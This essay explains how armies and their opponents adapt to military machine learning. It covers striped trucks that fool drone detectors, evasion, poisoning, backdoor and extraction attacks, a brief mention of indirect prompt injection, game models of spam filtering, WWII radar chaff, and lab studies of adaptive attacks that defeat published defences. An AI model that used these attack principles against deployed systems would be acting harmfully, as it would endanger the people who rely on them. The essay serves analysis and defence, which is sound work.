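# How militaries and their adversaries adapt to each other's use of machine learning

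## Learned systems in military use and how they can be attacked

Armed forces now use machine learning to find vehicles in drone footage, guide drones, drive ground robots and sort intelligence for commanders. The behaviour of these learned systems comes from a model fitted to data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Opponents study learned systems for ways to deceive or disable them, which is known as counter-AI. Each side reacts to the other, so the security of a learned system depends partly on how fast its owner detects a new attack and deploys a countermeasure.

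Ukrainian drones have been hunting military vehicles on roads in occupied Ukraine up to 200 kilometres behind the front, and some Russian trucks there now have vivid zebra stripes. *Zebra Trucks*, a report by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, quotes two specialists who think the paint may work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy explains that developers train a detector on a very large number of labelled pictures, and it learns which colours, patterns and textures go with each label. The detector should do worse on striped trucks if those pictures included none. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin expects any one paint job to work only briefly, since developers can retrain the detector on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The Russians can then change the pattern, and a truck with black-and-white swirls has already appeared. Both men are reasoning from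 how detectors work, and RFE/RL reports no count of strikes that the paint prevented.

### What militaries use machine learning for

Image analysis is the best-known military use of machine learning. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the programme's main software platform is the Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target, which a human analyst then checks. CSIS's figures imply that the system has roughly 80,000 users.

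Related methods work on sensor signals that the eye cannot read. A hyperspectral camera records many narrow bands of light, and a model can learn which mix of bands belongs to which material. The U.S. Naval Research Laboratory's *Naval Research Lab Sharpens Navy’s Sights with a Domain-Centric Path* (2026) describes a September 2025 experiment meant to speed up the use of AI on such data. The laboratory floated panels with camouflage coatings on the water to stand in for ships. The experiment provides little evidence of what the Navy has in service.

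Ukraine currently uses the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000. An operator selects an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone guides itself through the final attack. Some experts suspect that it can also find and strike targets without an operator. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation body, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

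CBS News (2026) watched two more functions at African Lion 2026, an American-led exercise in Morocco. ULTRA, a ground vehicle from the Seattle company Overland AI, drove itself around obstacles to a point an operator had clicked on a laptop, while a human controlled its machine gun remotely. In the operations centre, Maven, a decision-support system, gathered and ranked information for commanders, who still formally made the decisions. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said that one targeting decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

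The last function is office work. Maven includes tools built on large language models that answer questions about documents a user uploads. Another feature helps staff process requests to share intelligence with allies. CSIS describes the sharing process as notoriously slow.

Some of these systems are easier for an enemy to reach than others. A drone's detector takes in images of scenes that the enemy arranges, so the enemy can change its input using only paint. An office assistant reads documents, so an opponent first has to get a document into the material it is given.

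### How a classifier learns, and why it errs

A classifier takes an image as a long list of numbers, *x*, and gives a score to each possible label. The scores depend on the model's parameters, θ, which number from a handful to hundreds of billions. Developers start with labelled examples and a loss function, L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model gives the correct label, *y*, a poor score. Training adjusts θ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss over the examples. After enough steps, the model labels most of the training images correctly, and the developers either freeze it or keep updating it in service.

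This procedure does not specify which patterns should matter. If most military trucks in the training set are forest green or carry the letter Z, the model will rely on those features because doing so lowers the loss.

An attacker can use the same procedure to adjust the image instead of θ. The attacker searches for the change δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible while keeping the size of δ within a limit ε. The simplest version computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, all in a single step. Stronger versions take many smaller steps and trim δ back to the limit after each one. The limit can apply to the largest change to any pixel, the total change, or the number of pixels changed.

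Small changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and changing all of them in the worst direction, by amounts too small for a person to see, can shift the final score a lot. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), demonstrates this with a photograph of the university's Healy Hall. A common image classifier labelled the building a castle with 85.8 percent confidence, a fair guess for a model with no label for universities. After an attack program of no more than 20 lines had run for about a second, the classifier labelled the altered picture a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence, although it looks the same as the original to a human.

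The zebra stripes are obvious to anyone and don't have to be calculated. If they work, they work differently, by pushing the truck "out of distribution", into a region of possible images where the training examples placed no constraint on the model's answer. Other changes of this sort have been just as crude. Russia laid tyres on the wings of parked aircraft in 2023, and the following year the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many vision models to recognise a plane. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) describes an experiment in which rotating a revolver was enough to make a vision system identify it as a mousetrap.

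Attackers may normally use crude methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples for which the detector's results were uncertain, the researchers found 100 deliberate attempts to fool it. The fraudsters had cropped, masked and blurred their images without using optimisation.

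### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the stage at which they strike, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a deployed model so that the model gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. The striped trucks and the triceratops are both examples. For language models, the nearest equivalent is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in a document or web page that someone else will ask the model to process. An assistant that summarises uploaded documents is exposed to this in principle.

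In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, either generally or only when a chosen trigger appears. The second kind is called a backdoor. The attacker might add a small patch to some training images and change their labels, so that the model learns to assign the chosen label to anything that carries the patch. Lohn gives a hypothetical example from logistics. An adversary doctors the records from which an ordering system learns, so that a month in which more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan is followed by a month in which Syria receives half its usual oil for tanks. To halve Syria's oil, the adversary then only has to get enough extra screws sent to Kazakhstan.

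Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice, because it requires some control over training. The real incidents they list involved civilian systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, Google's spam filter, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Similarly, if Ukrainian developers retrain a detector on pictures of striped trucks, they are training it on objects whose appearance the Russian army chose. NIST calls an attack "clean-label" poisoning when the adversary controls the examples but not the labels, and a repainted truck that Ukrainian staff photograph and label fits that description. It is unclear whether an army could exploit this on purpose, since it would have to guess which pictures end up in the training set. Lohn describes the general dilemma for defenders, who can prevent further poisoning by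 freezing a model but need to update it to keep up with evasion.

Extraction attacks also target deployed models. The attacker queries a model and uses its answers to recover the model itself or information about its training data. NIST classifies these as privacy attacks and uses "model extraction" only for theft of the model itself. Lohn reports that a few hundred or a few thousand observations can be enough to work out how a model behaves. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that found attackers cannot extract an exact copy, but an attacker may settle for a model that performs about as well on the same task. For a military, a leak of training data could itself be serious if the data were classified. More often, attackers steal a model because having it makes evasion much easier.

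### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure, parameters and training data. NIST also counts adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past a particular defence, as white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the results. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's structure but not its parameters.

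Militaries can sometimes get white-box access to an enemy's model during a war. Lohn had an exact copy of the target model in the Healy Hall attack, and he compares his position to that of an army that has recovered a crashed spy drone and can design camouflage against its software. The comparison is plausible because cheap attack drones often come down in enemy territory, but the army would still have to extract a usable model from a damaged and possibly encrypted computer.

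Black-box attacks look harder in the field than in theory. Recent methods need only the model's final label for each query and typically succeed in fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can easily send that many to a commercial web service, but a truck fleet that learns how a drone has classified it by being hit or spared has no realistic way to make that many.

An attacker without access to the target model can use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, building a white-box attack on it, and using the result against the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between labels. Lohn expected the doctored picture of Healy Hall to fool many other classifiers, but he thought it would be much harder to make them all answer "triceratops" without access to them. A crew disguising a truck has the easier task, since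 any answer other than "military vehicle" will do. But the crew faces a detector that examines many regions of an image at several scales, and the disguise has to work despite changes in angle, distance and light.

### The rest of the system

The model is one part of a chain. A sensor records the scene, a data link carries the recording, software on a computer prepares it and runs the model, and an operator acts on the result. An opponent can attack any of these by hiding the scene in smoke, jamming the link, breaking into the computer, or misleading the operator with a decoy that would fool a person too. NIST limits its taxonomy to attacks that exploit how models learn from data, and leaves attacks on the computing platform to ordinary cybersecurity. Waltzman and Szayna draw a similar distinction, noting that the classical definition of a computer breach requires unauthorised access, while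 an opponent can deceive a learned system without it.

Their article opens with an American tank brigade whose new vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, leading its crews to shoot at their own side. The story is based on a real event in which the tanks had no machine vision and people made the mistake.

These attacks can be hard to tell apart from outside. A drone may fly past a striped truck because its detector failed to recognize the truck, its link was jammed or its operator was distracted. Only the first is evidence about the model's robustness, meaning how well it keeps its performance when inputs change.

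Other parts of the chain can also compensate when a model fails. Lohn describes a car whose camera reads a doctored stop sign as a speed limit. The car may still stop if its laser detects crossing traffic, or if its software takes into account that junctions usually have stop signs. In Ukraine the safeguard is the person at the screen. Humphreys points out that a human sees through the zebra stripes at once. The paint therefore helps mainly where operators rely on software to tell them where to look. They will rely on it more if one person oversees several drones at a time, which RFE/RL suggests is possible.

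### Failure without an enemy

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Maven's algorithms also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. NIST treats such inaccuracy as outside its subject.

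The jungle and the zebra stripes pose much the same technical problem, since both present the model with images unlike its training data. The first remedy for both is more data, which is expensive because one algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. The US Army is trying to supply that data in advance. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes how the Army trains its target-recognition models on imagery from many environments so that they can pick out hidden or camouflaged targets.

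Developers can repair a model that fails in jungle by collecting more pictures of jungle, and the repair lasts because the jungle does not change in response. But an opponent who paints stripes to fool a model will paint something else after seeing that the stripes have stopped working. A test in unfamiliar terrain therefore shows how fragile a model is, but not how long a repair will last against an opponent.

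### Are defenders losing?

The executive summary of Lohn's December 2020 primer describes the contest between attackers and defenders of machine learning as a "cat-and-mouse game" and adds that "Defenders appear to be losing". Waltzman and Szayna had already written of a "raging competition" between the two in November 2019. National Defense Magazine later covered Lohn's primer for a military readership and, in the passage that CSET excerpted, warned of an "interminable battle" over AI systems.

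Lohn gives three reasons for his judgement. Finding a new attack takes fewer resources than retraining a model. Developers often cannot patch a learned system as they would ordinary software, because the weakness is spread through the parameters, with no single faulty line to correct. The defences then available were also narrow. One that worked against attackers who limited the average change per pixel might fail against those who limited the maximum change.

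He also qualifies the claim more than the famous sentence suggests. He writes that nobody can tell whether attackers or defenders have the advantage until the field settles on its techniques, and that defences can make attacks harder in some cases. He puts most of his hope in redundancy and human oversight, which are outside the model. He acknowledges that writing an attack is only part of an operation, and that getting it in front of the target is harder in some cases than in others.

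The judgement is nearly six years old, and the primer tested no military system. It is best read as a hypothesis with at least two parts. The first is that attacks on models beat defences, which laboratories can check. The second, that this advantage carries over to fielded systems with sensors, operators and supply chains, seems much less certain. For the trucks, it depends on whether Ukraine can collect and label data, retrain its models and distribute them faster than Russian crews can repaint. Brave1's spokesman said that his side was "continuously adapting" but would not discuss specifics.

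## Models of mutual adaptation and the wartime radar contest

Computer scientists have been modelling contests like the one between truck crews and detector developers since at least 2004. They have mostly used email spam as the test case, because data on spam are plentiful and spammers adapt. Their models show what each side can gain from speed, secrecy and knowledge of the other's costs. None of the models contains data from a war, so this section compares them with the contest between British bombers and German radar from 1940 to 1945.

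### Spam filtering as a game

Early spam filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that the usual methods for handling changing data don't solve this problem, because they allow the data to drift over time but not in response to the classifier.

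Their game is between the owner of a classifier and an adversary who produces malicious items. Each item is a list of features, *x*, such as the words in a message. The owner incurs a cost to measure each feature, gains from correct decisions and loses from errors. The adversary can change a malicious item *x* into A(*x*), at a cost W(*x*, A(*x*)), and gains *G* if the classifier accepts the result as innocent. The adversary cannot alter innocent items.

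The adversary looks for the alteration with the lowest *W* that will get an item accepted, and makes it only if *W* is less than *G*. This limits the attack, since a spammer won't rewrite an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything. A truck crew can add paint to their truck but must leave it able to carry supplies.

Dalvi and colleagues worked out the details for naive Bayes, which was then the standard method for filtering spam. A naive Bayes filter gives each word a score, which is the logarithm of how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the scores of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer therefore has to find the least burdensome set of changes that brings the total below the threshold.

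The filter's owner can do the same calculation in reverse. Given a message *x*′, the owner finds every spam message that a rational spammer would have sent as *x*′ and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(*x*′ | spam) = Σ P(*x* | spam), over all *x* for which A(*x*) = *x*′

The adversary-aware filter uses this total where an ordinary filter would use P(*x*′ | spam).

The team tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. Against the same attack, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. It was less successful when the spammer could replace words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

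The ordinary filter failed because it was trained on spam sent before spammers responded to it. More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the filter could already recognize that spam fairly well and spammers had stopped sending it. Retraining on the latest spam helps, but only until spammers adapt again.

The recovery from 481 misses to 93 overstates how well a defender would do in practice. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs, that nobody had poisoned the training data, and that the spammer was unaware of the new filter. Over many rounds, the two sides never settled into stable strategies. The spammer added words that the current filter treated as innocent, and the next filter learned to associate those words with spam. The spammer then dropped them, so they appeared only in legitimate mail and began to look innocent again. As a result, the filter's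 performance swung between two levels. Something similar might happen with paint if retraining a detector on striped trucks makes it worse at recognising green ones.

The tests did not cover the game's cost of measurement, because measuring the features of an email costs almost nothing. An army may have to buy a different sensor or fly another sortie to get another measurement, so this cost could matter much more in a military version.

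### Who gains by moving second

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a move and the follower sees it before responding. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, cast the owner of a spam filter as the leader because spammers can probe a filter once it is in service. The owner has to choose the parameters *w* that minimize its loss after the spammers have made their best response to *w*.

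They tested this approach on four email collections sorted by date, training filters on samples of the oldest 4,000 messages and testing them on all later ones. The two best game-based filters beat ordinary ones on the three collections that covered about three to seven years. The fourth covered only about two months and showed no significant advantage, probably because the spam had barely changed. Across all four collections, the best game-based filter did significantly better than logistic regression, a standard method, in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. But the spammers in these archives were reacting to the filters they faced at the time, not to the ones in the experiment. The result therefore shows that anticipating an opponent helps a model stay accurate for longer, but not how well the model would do against an opponent who was studying it.

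They designed one filter on the assumption that spammers want to do its owner as much harm as possible. It beat the ordinary filters, but it won only 9 comparisons against the best game-based filter and lost 48. Spammers want to sell things, so a defender who assumes pure malice prepares for unprofitable attacks. An enemy army also has aims, such as getting its trucks to the front, though these conflict with the defender's aims far more directly than a spammer's do.

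If one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, moving second is never a disadvantage. Let f(θ, μ) be the defender's loss when the defender picks model θ and the attacker picks disguise μ. Then

min over θ of [max over μ of f(θ, μ)] ≥ max over μ of [min over θ of f(θ, μ)]

The left side is the defender's loss when the defender commits first, and the right side is the loss when the attacker does.

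An invented example shows how much it can matter which side commits first. Suppose trucks can be painted in two schemes, and a detector finds 90 percent of trucks in the scheme it was built for and 30 percent in the other. If the detector's developers commit first and the truck crews find out, the crews pick the other scheme and the detector finds 30 percent. If the crews commit first and the developers find out, it finds 90 percent. If neither side can see the other's choice, each does best by choosing at random, and the detector finds 60 percent on average. Secrecy therefore improves the result for whichever side has to move first by an average of 30 percentage points.

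War has no fixed order of turns. According to Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, the relative speed at which the two sides adapt determines which one leads, or moves first, and which one follows. Spammers can tailor their messages to a filter that stays in place for months, which makes the filter's owner the leader. But if the owner retrains every couple of hours and the spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers become the leaders, because each new batch of spam soon meets a filter that has already adjusted to it. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, when the difference in speed is large enough and both sides learn sensibly, play converges to the outcome in which the slower side leads.

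If a crew can repaint a truck in an afternoon and developers need weeks to retrain and distribute a detector, the crew moves second. In the theorem, the classifier's owner can choose how quickly to update it, which is realistic for an online platform with abundant data and computing power but much less so for an army short of labelled pictures.

A follower that reacts quickly can also be predictable. Zrnic and colleagues describe ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage by raising fares, and then logged back on. An adversary could similarly exploit an army that retrains on whatever it photographs by repainting trucks so that even correctly labeled photos mislead the model, a technique called clean-label poisoning.

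In *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023), Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues later used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with rewards, to tune both black-box attacks on image classifiers and the defences against them. They found that it helps to detect suspicious series of queries and refuse or mislead the sender, but that attackers who adapt to such defences get through unless the defence adapts too. Their software tuned an attack's known settings, but they did not think anyone could yet automate the invention of a new kind of setting. All of these games have that limitation, so the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model can choose the best words to add but can't invent the trick of putting the text in a picture.

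### Many attackers and layered defences

The games above have one attacker and one defence. Lohn's April 2025 preprint, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers large numbers of AI agents trying to break into a computer network with several layers of defence. The model concerns cyber intrusion rather than deceiving classifiers, but it gives relative speed a precise meaning.

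An intruder needs a time τ to get through each layer. Meanwhile, the defender detects intruders at a rate λ, for example 0.1 per hour. The product λτ is the number of detections to expect during the time it takes to beat one layer. Because 1/τ is the attacker's speed, λτ is also the ratio of the defender's speed to the attacker's, and Lohn calls it the "defensive speed advantage". When λτ = 1, an intruder has a probability of e⁻¹, or 37 percent, of getting through a layer unnoticed. For *n* layers the probability is e^(−λτ*n*). If *N* independent intruders try, the probability that at least one succeeds is

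L = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ*n*))^*N* ≈ *N* · e^(−λτ*n*), when L is small

The risk of a breach grows in proportion to the number of attacks, *N*, but exponentially as the defender's relative speed, λτ, falls. With 20 layers and λτ = 1, it takes about 485,000 attacks to raise the chance of a breach to 1 in 1,000. With λτ = 0.5, it takes only 22 attacks. Halving λτ therefore raises the risk as much as multiplying the number of attacks by 22,000. The defender can offset a tenfold increase in attacks by raising λτ from 1 to about 1.12.

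If AI made attackers and defenders faster by the same factor, λτ would stay the same. Attackers could fit more attempts into each month, but that would only raise *N*. Lohn adds that some steps are hard to speed up, such as phishing, where the attacker has to wait for a person to open the email. Defenders can also add delays by requiring human approval for risky actions.

He then drops the assumption that attacks are independent and lets each attacker learn, so a layer stays broken once that attacker has beaten it. Defenders can still hold out if they detect enough failed attempts. With 15 layers that each take 20 attempts to break on average, and a 5 percent chance of detecting each attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is less than 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate cuts this to about 1 in 100 million.

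Ratios this large depend on having many layers, and a drone's target detector may have only one or two. With a single layer, halving λτ raises an attacker's chance of success from 37 to 61 percent, which is serious but far less than a factor of 22,000. The layers also have to fail independently. Detectors trained on similar pictures probably won't, because an attack that fools one often fools the others. A camera, a radar and a human analyst come closer to failing independently.

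Detection also means something different in Lohn's model, where the defender removes an intruder on detection and then repairs the broken layers. A truck that has fooled a detector sets off no alarm, so λ could be close to zero. His formula supports paying more attention to relative speed than to the number of attackers, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over to military classifiers.

### The time a system spends exposed

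How long does a defender take to respond? In 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, adapted a well-known military model of decision-making to AI systems under attack. The American fighter pilot John Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage. The RAND version assigns a timescale to each stage:

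- **Observe and orient:** detecting the attack. The time is "highly variable" and depends on luck, on how often staff check the system's output, and on statistical alerts.
- **Decide:** developing software patches, countermeasures and new tactics, which takes days to weeks.
- **Act:** deploying the changes. Software updates take hours, and training personnel takes weeks.

Zhang and colleagues give no measurements for these timescales, which are best treated as informed estimates. They believe that a discovered attack can be used only once, because retraining a model against a specific example is easy. This seems to conflict with the 2020 CSET primer by Lohn, who also co-authored the RAND report. He argued there that defenders were losing partly because retraining costs more than finding a new attack. Both claims can be right, since retraining may be quick but still cost more than finding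 the next attack, and a patch against one pattern may not work against another.

Detecting attacks is the weak point in defending a model. An attack that hides an object from the model produces no output for anyone to question, and Zhang and colleagues note that such attacks are designed to be hard to notice. They recommend having people monitor the algorithms for patterns of failure.

An example with invented numbers shows how these delays add up. If a defender needs 14 days to detect a new attack, 10 to develop a repair and 21 to field it, the adaptation cycle, *L*, is 45 days. If the enemy introduces a new attack every *T* = 60 days, the system is exposed for *L*/*T* = 45/60, or 75 percent of the time. If the enemy instead waits for each repair before starting 60 days of work on the next attack, a full round lasts 105 days and the system is exposed for *L*/(*L* + *T*) = 45/105, or 43 percent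 of the time.

| Invented case | Adaptation cycle | New attack every 60 days | 60 days of work after each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection 14 days, repair 10, fielding 21 | 45 days | 75% exposed | 43% exposed |
| Detection in 2 days | 33 days | 55% | 35% |
| Fielding in 1 day | 25 days | 42% | 29% |
| Detection in 90 days | 121 days | 100% | 67% |

A day saved at any stage has the same effect, because the total delay is the sum of the stages. In this example, the defender gains more from fast fielding than from fast detection. Detection still deserves special attention because an attack that nobody notices can keep working indefinitely, whereas a repair might take weeks.

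The benefit of faster detection also depends on how often the enemy introduces new attacks. If a new attack arrived every 30 days, the system would be exposed all the time whether the cycle took 45 days or 33. Faster detection would help only if it brought the whole cycle below 30 days.

The calculation assumes that attacks arrive at regular intervals. If they arrived at random, still averaging one every 60 days, some would overlap and the 75 percent figure would fall to 53 percent. The calculation also treats an exposed system as completely exposed, although an attack might work only some of the time or fool only one of several sensors. It assumes that repairs last, although retraining can bring old weaknesses back. It leaves out costs and the possibility that defenders find a weakness before the enemy does.

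Perhaps the calculation's most serious omission is timing. It counts every day equally, but an attacker who can choose when to reveal a new method will save it for a day that matters, as the British did in 1943.

### Radar and chaff, 1940 to 1945

Between 1940 and 1942, Germany built a night defence that relied on radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* describes a grid of boxes covering occupied Europe, each with a night fighter that carried a short-range radar. Controllers tracked the bombers on ground radar and steered the fighter towards one. Early in this period neither air force had a clear advantage, as both were still struggling with early equipment and organisation.

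**August 1941 to early 1943.** Britain and Germany both worked out how to blind such a system. A strip of foil cut to about half a radar's wavelength returns a strong echo, so a cloud of falling strips can look like a formation of aircraft. The British called the strips Window, the Germans called them Düppel, and they are now called chaff. *Düppel considerations*, an archive page on a wartime German timetable of the subject, has an entry for August 1941 and records a "professors' conference" on 19 January 1942 about countering the threat. British scientists developed Window in 1942 and had shown by early 1943 that it would be very effective, according to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*.

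Both sides held back from using chaff. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that the British feared the Luftwaffe would copy the idea and use it against British radar. The Germans likewise feared that the RAF would use it against German radar.

On the night of 24 to 25 July 1943, the RAF dropped Window for the first time, in a raid on Hamburg. According to the military-history blog Weapons and Warfare, 746 aircraft bombed the city, and the crews learned about Window only at the briefing that afternoon. German radar stations along the route reported impossible numbers of aircraft. The History Learning Site quotes reported transmissions in which controllers told pilots "The enemy are reproducing themselves" and "I cannot control you". Searchlights over Hamburg pointed at aircraft that did not exist. A newspaper article reprinted in Heinl Radio News Service's *Heinl radio business letter*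 (1945) claimed that British losses were the lowest for any heavy attack on Germany.

The quickest German answer in summer 1943 was to depend less on radar. Major Hajo Herrmann had been experimenting with tactics known as Wild Boar, in which fighters attacked bombers over the target without close control from the ground. This was dangerous because German anti-aircraft guns were firing at the same bombers. One Weapons and Warfare account says Hermann Göring authorised a full Wild Boar wing before the Hamburg raid, while another says he did so because of the tactic's success after the raid. Both agree that Herrmann's idea did not start as an answer to Window. General Josef Kammhuber, who ran the night-fighter force, had stuck to close radar control and asked for more radar sets.

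**Autumn 1943 to 1945.** Changes to equipment took months. German night fighters began to receive a new radar, the SN-2, which the existing strips barely affected because it used a longer wavelength. The Luftwaffe also began dropping its own foil over England, as the British had expected. In July 1944 a German crew mistakenly landed a night fighter with an SN-2 at an English airfield. The British examined the radar and used strips of the right length against it.

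German experts knew about the weakness to chaff and held a conference on countering it 18 months before the bombing of Hamburg. The air force had not fielded a fix by then, and the defence collapsed in a single night. A count of the vulnerabilities known in 1942 would have overstated how well prepared the Germans were.

### Using or withholding a countermeasure

Britain and Germany faced the same dilemma. A countermeasure brings no benefit until somebody uses it, but using it shows the enemy both that it exists and how to copy it. A side that thinks only about these effects should use the countermeasure when

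*g* × *L*_enemy > *h* × *L*_own

where *g* is the daily benefit while the enemy has no answer and *L*_enemy is the length of the enemy's adaptation cycle. On the right, *h* is the daily harm from the enemy's copy and *L*_own is the time needed to answer it.

Delay makes sense if a side spends the time preparing its own answer, which reduces *L*_own, or if an operation is coming for which surprise would be especially valuable. The danger is that the enemy acts first or quietly prepares a defence. In 1943 Britain was bombing Germany far more heavily than Germany was bombing Britain, so *g* was probably much larger than *h*, and in hindsight the British look too cautious. But the Germans would presumably have adapted earlier if Britain had used Window earlier, so nobody can say how many bombers an earlier start would have saved over the whole war.

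The dilemma is different for attacks on learned systems, because a pattern designed to fool a particular model may stop working after a routine update, and the attacker may not find out until it fails in use. Window kept its value for as long as German radars stayed on the same wavelengths. The risk of an unnoticed update favours early use, but if Zhang and colleagues are right that a discovered attack works only once, an army also has good reason to save it for an important operation.

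### How far the radar comparison holds

Zhang and colleagues propose the electronic warfare of the Second World War as a reference point for military AI. They conclude that militaries need to recognise quickly when an enemy has defeated a system, remove it from the battlefield and issue a replacement. This part of the comparison applies to machine learning, and it agrees with the models. Hamburg also shows the danger of uniformity. One trick worked against an entire air-defence network because its radars shared a few wavelengths, and a single attack could similarly work against every drone that runs the same detector.

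However, the delays occur at different stages. German controllers knew within minutes that something was wrong, because their screens filled with echoes. The repair took months, because chaff exploits the way radio waves reflect and the Germans needed different equipment to get around it. With a learned system, the repair may be a software update that takes hours to send out, while detection could take months. A military that based its priorities on Hamburg might invest in fast repairs when its real problem was noticing the attack.

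Anyone who picked up a foil strip could measure it, cut more, and use them against any radar on that wavelength. A captured camouflage pattern, by contrast, threatens its inventor only if the inventor's own models have similar weaknesses. That could easily be the case if both armies build on the same public models and datasets. Researchers publish most of the general methods openly, as Zhang and colleagues observe, but an army can still keep secret which model it uses and which attack it has prepared.

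Finally, attackers could get the information they needed more easily in 1943. A radar transmits on its working frequency, so anyone with a suitable receiver can work out how long to cut the strips. A camera gives off no signal that reveals the model behind it, so an attacker has to capture a drone or steal the software to learn about it, or else rely on a transfer attack.

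## Laboratory contests between attacks and defences

An army that wants to fool an enemy's detector first has to learn something about the model inside it. Laboratory researchers usually skip this step by giving the attacker the model, then test whether any defence holds up. Their experiments are therefore a fair test of the first half of Lohn's hypothesis, that attacks on models beat defences, but a much weaker test of whether this is true in the field.

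### The standard experiment

Most of these experiments use small public collections of images. A common choice is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one of ten kinds of object, such as a truck. A good ordinary classifier labels about 95 percent of the test pictures correctly.

Researchers take a published defence and fix a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change each picture. The attacker usually has white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a common limit is ε = 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. The altered picture looks the same to a person. The researchers then attack every test picture and compare the classifier's accuracy before and after.

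The usual attack, projected gradient descent, starts at or near the original picture and repeats the step

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ᵢ + α · sign(∇L(*x*ᵢ, *y*)))

up to thousands of times. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction of each step, α is its size, and Proj trims the change back to ε. The accuracy of an undefended classifier falls to roughly zero.

If a defended classifier still labels half of the pictures correctly during an attack, the defence's inventors report 50 percent accuracy under attack. That figure is a claim about every possible change within ε, but they have tested only some of those changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful method is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas its inventors have to show that no method can succeed. Athalye and his colleagues therefore ask for an adaptive attack,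 which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

### Why old attacks flatter a defence

A detector for altered pictures of handwritten digits shows how much the choice of attack matters. Its inventors attacked an ordinary classifier, collected the altered pictures, and retrained the classifier with an eleventh label, "adversarial", alongside the ten digits. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt this detector and tested it twice.

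In the first test, the attacker did not know about the retrained classifier and aimed at the original one. The retrained classifier flagged 98.5 percent of the attacks and gave the correct digit for half of the rest, so only 7 or 8 of every 1,000 attacks succeeded. In the second test, Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack program directly on the retrained classifier, so the program had to avoid the eleventh label too. Every attack succeeded, and the changes to the pictures were on average only about 10 percent larger. The retrained classifier had learned to recognise the changes that one procedure made when aimed at one model, and the attacker could easily produce different ones.

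Averages can also hide weaknesses. Suppose each of two old attacks fools a classifier on 40 out of 100 pictures. Tested separately, each leaves an accuracy of 60 percent. But if the two attacks work on different pictures, an attacker who tries both will fool the classifier on 80, leaving an accuracy of 20 percent. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting a picture as safe only if every attack fails on it.

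### The record from 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods from seven papers. Six did much worse than their inventors had reported, even against a strong attack that ignored the detector. When the attack took the detector into account, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as images of digits. Carlini and Wagner also tried the eleventh-label method on CIFAR-10, a dataset its inventors had made no claims about, and found it could catch 70 percent of attacks only by wrongly flagging 40 percent of ordinary pictures.

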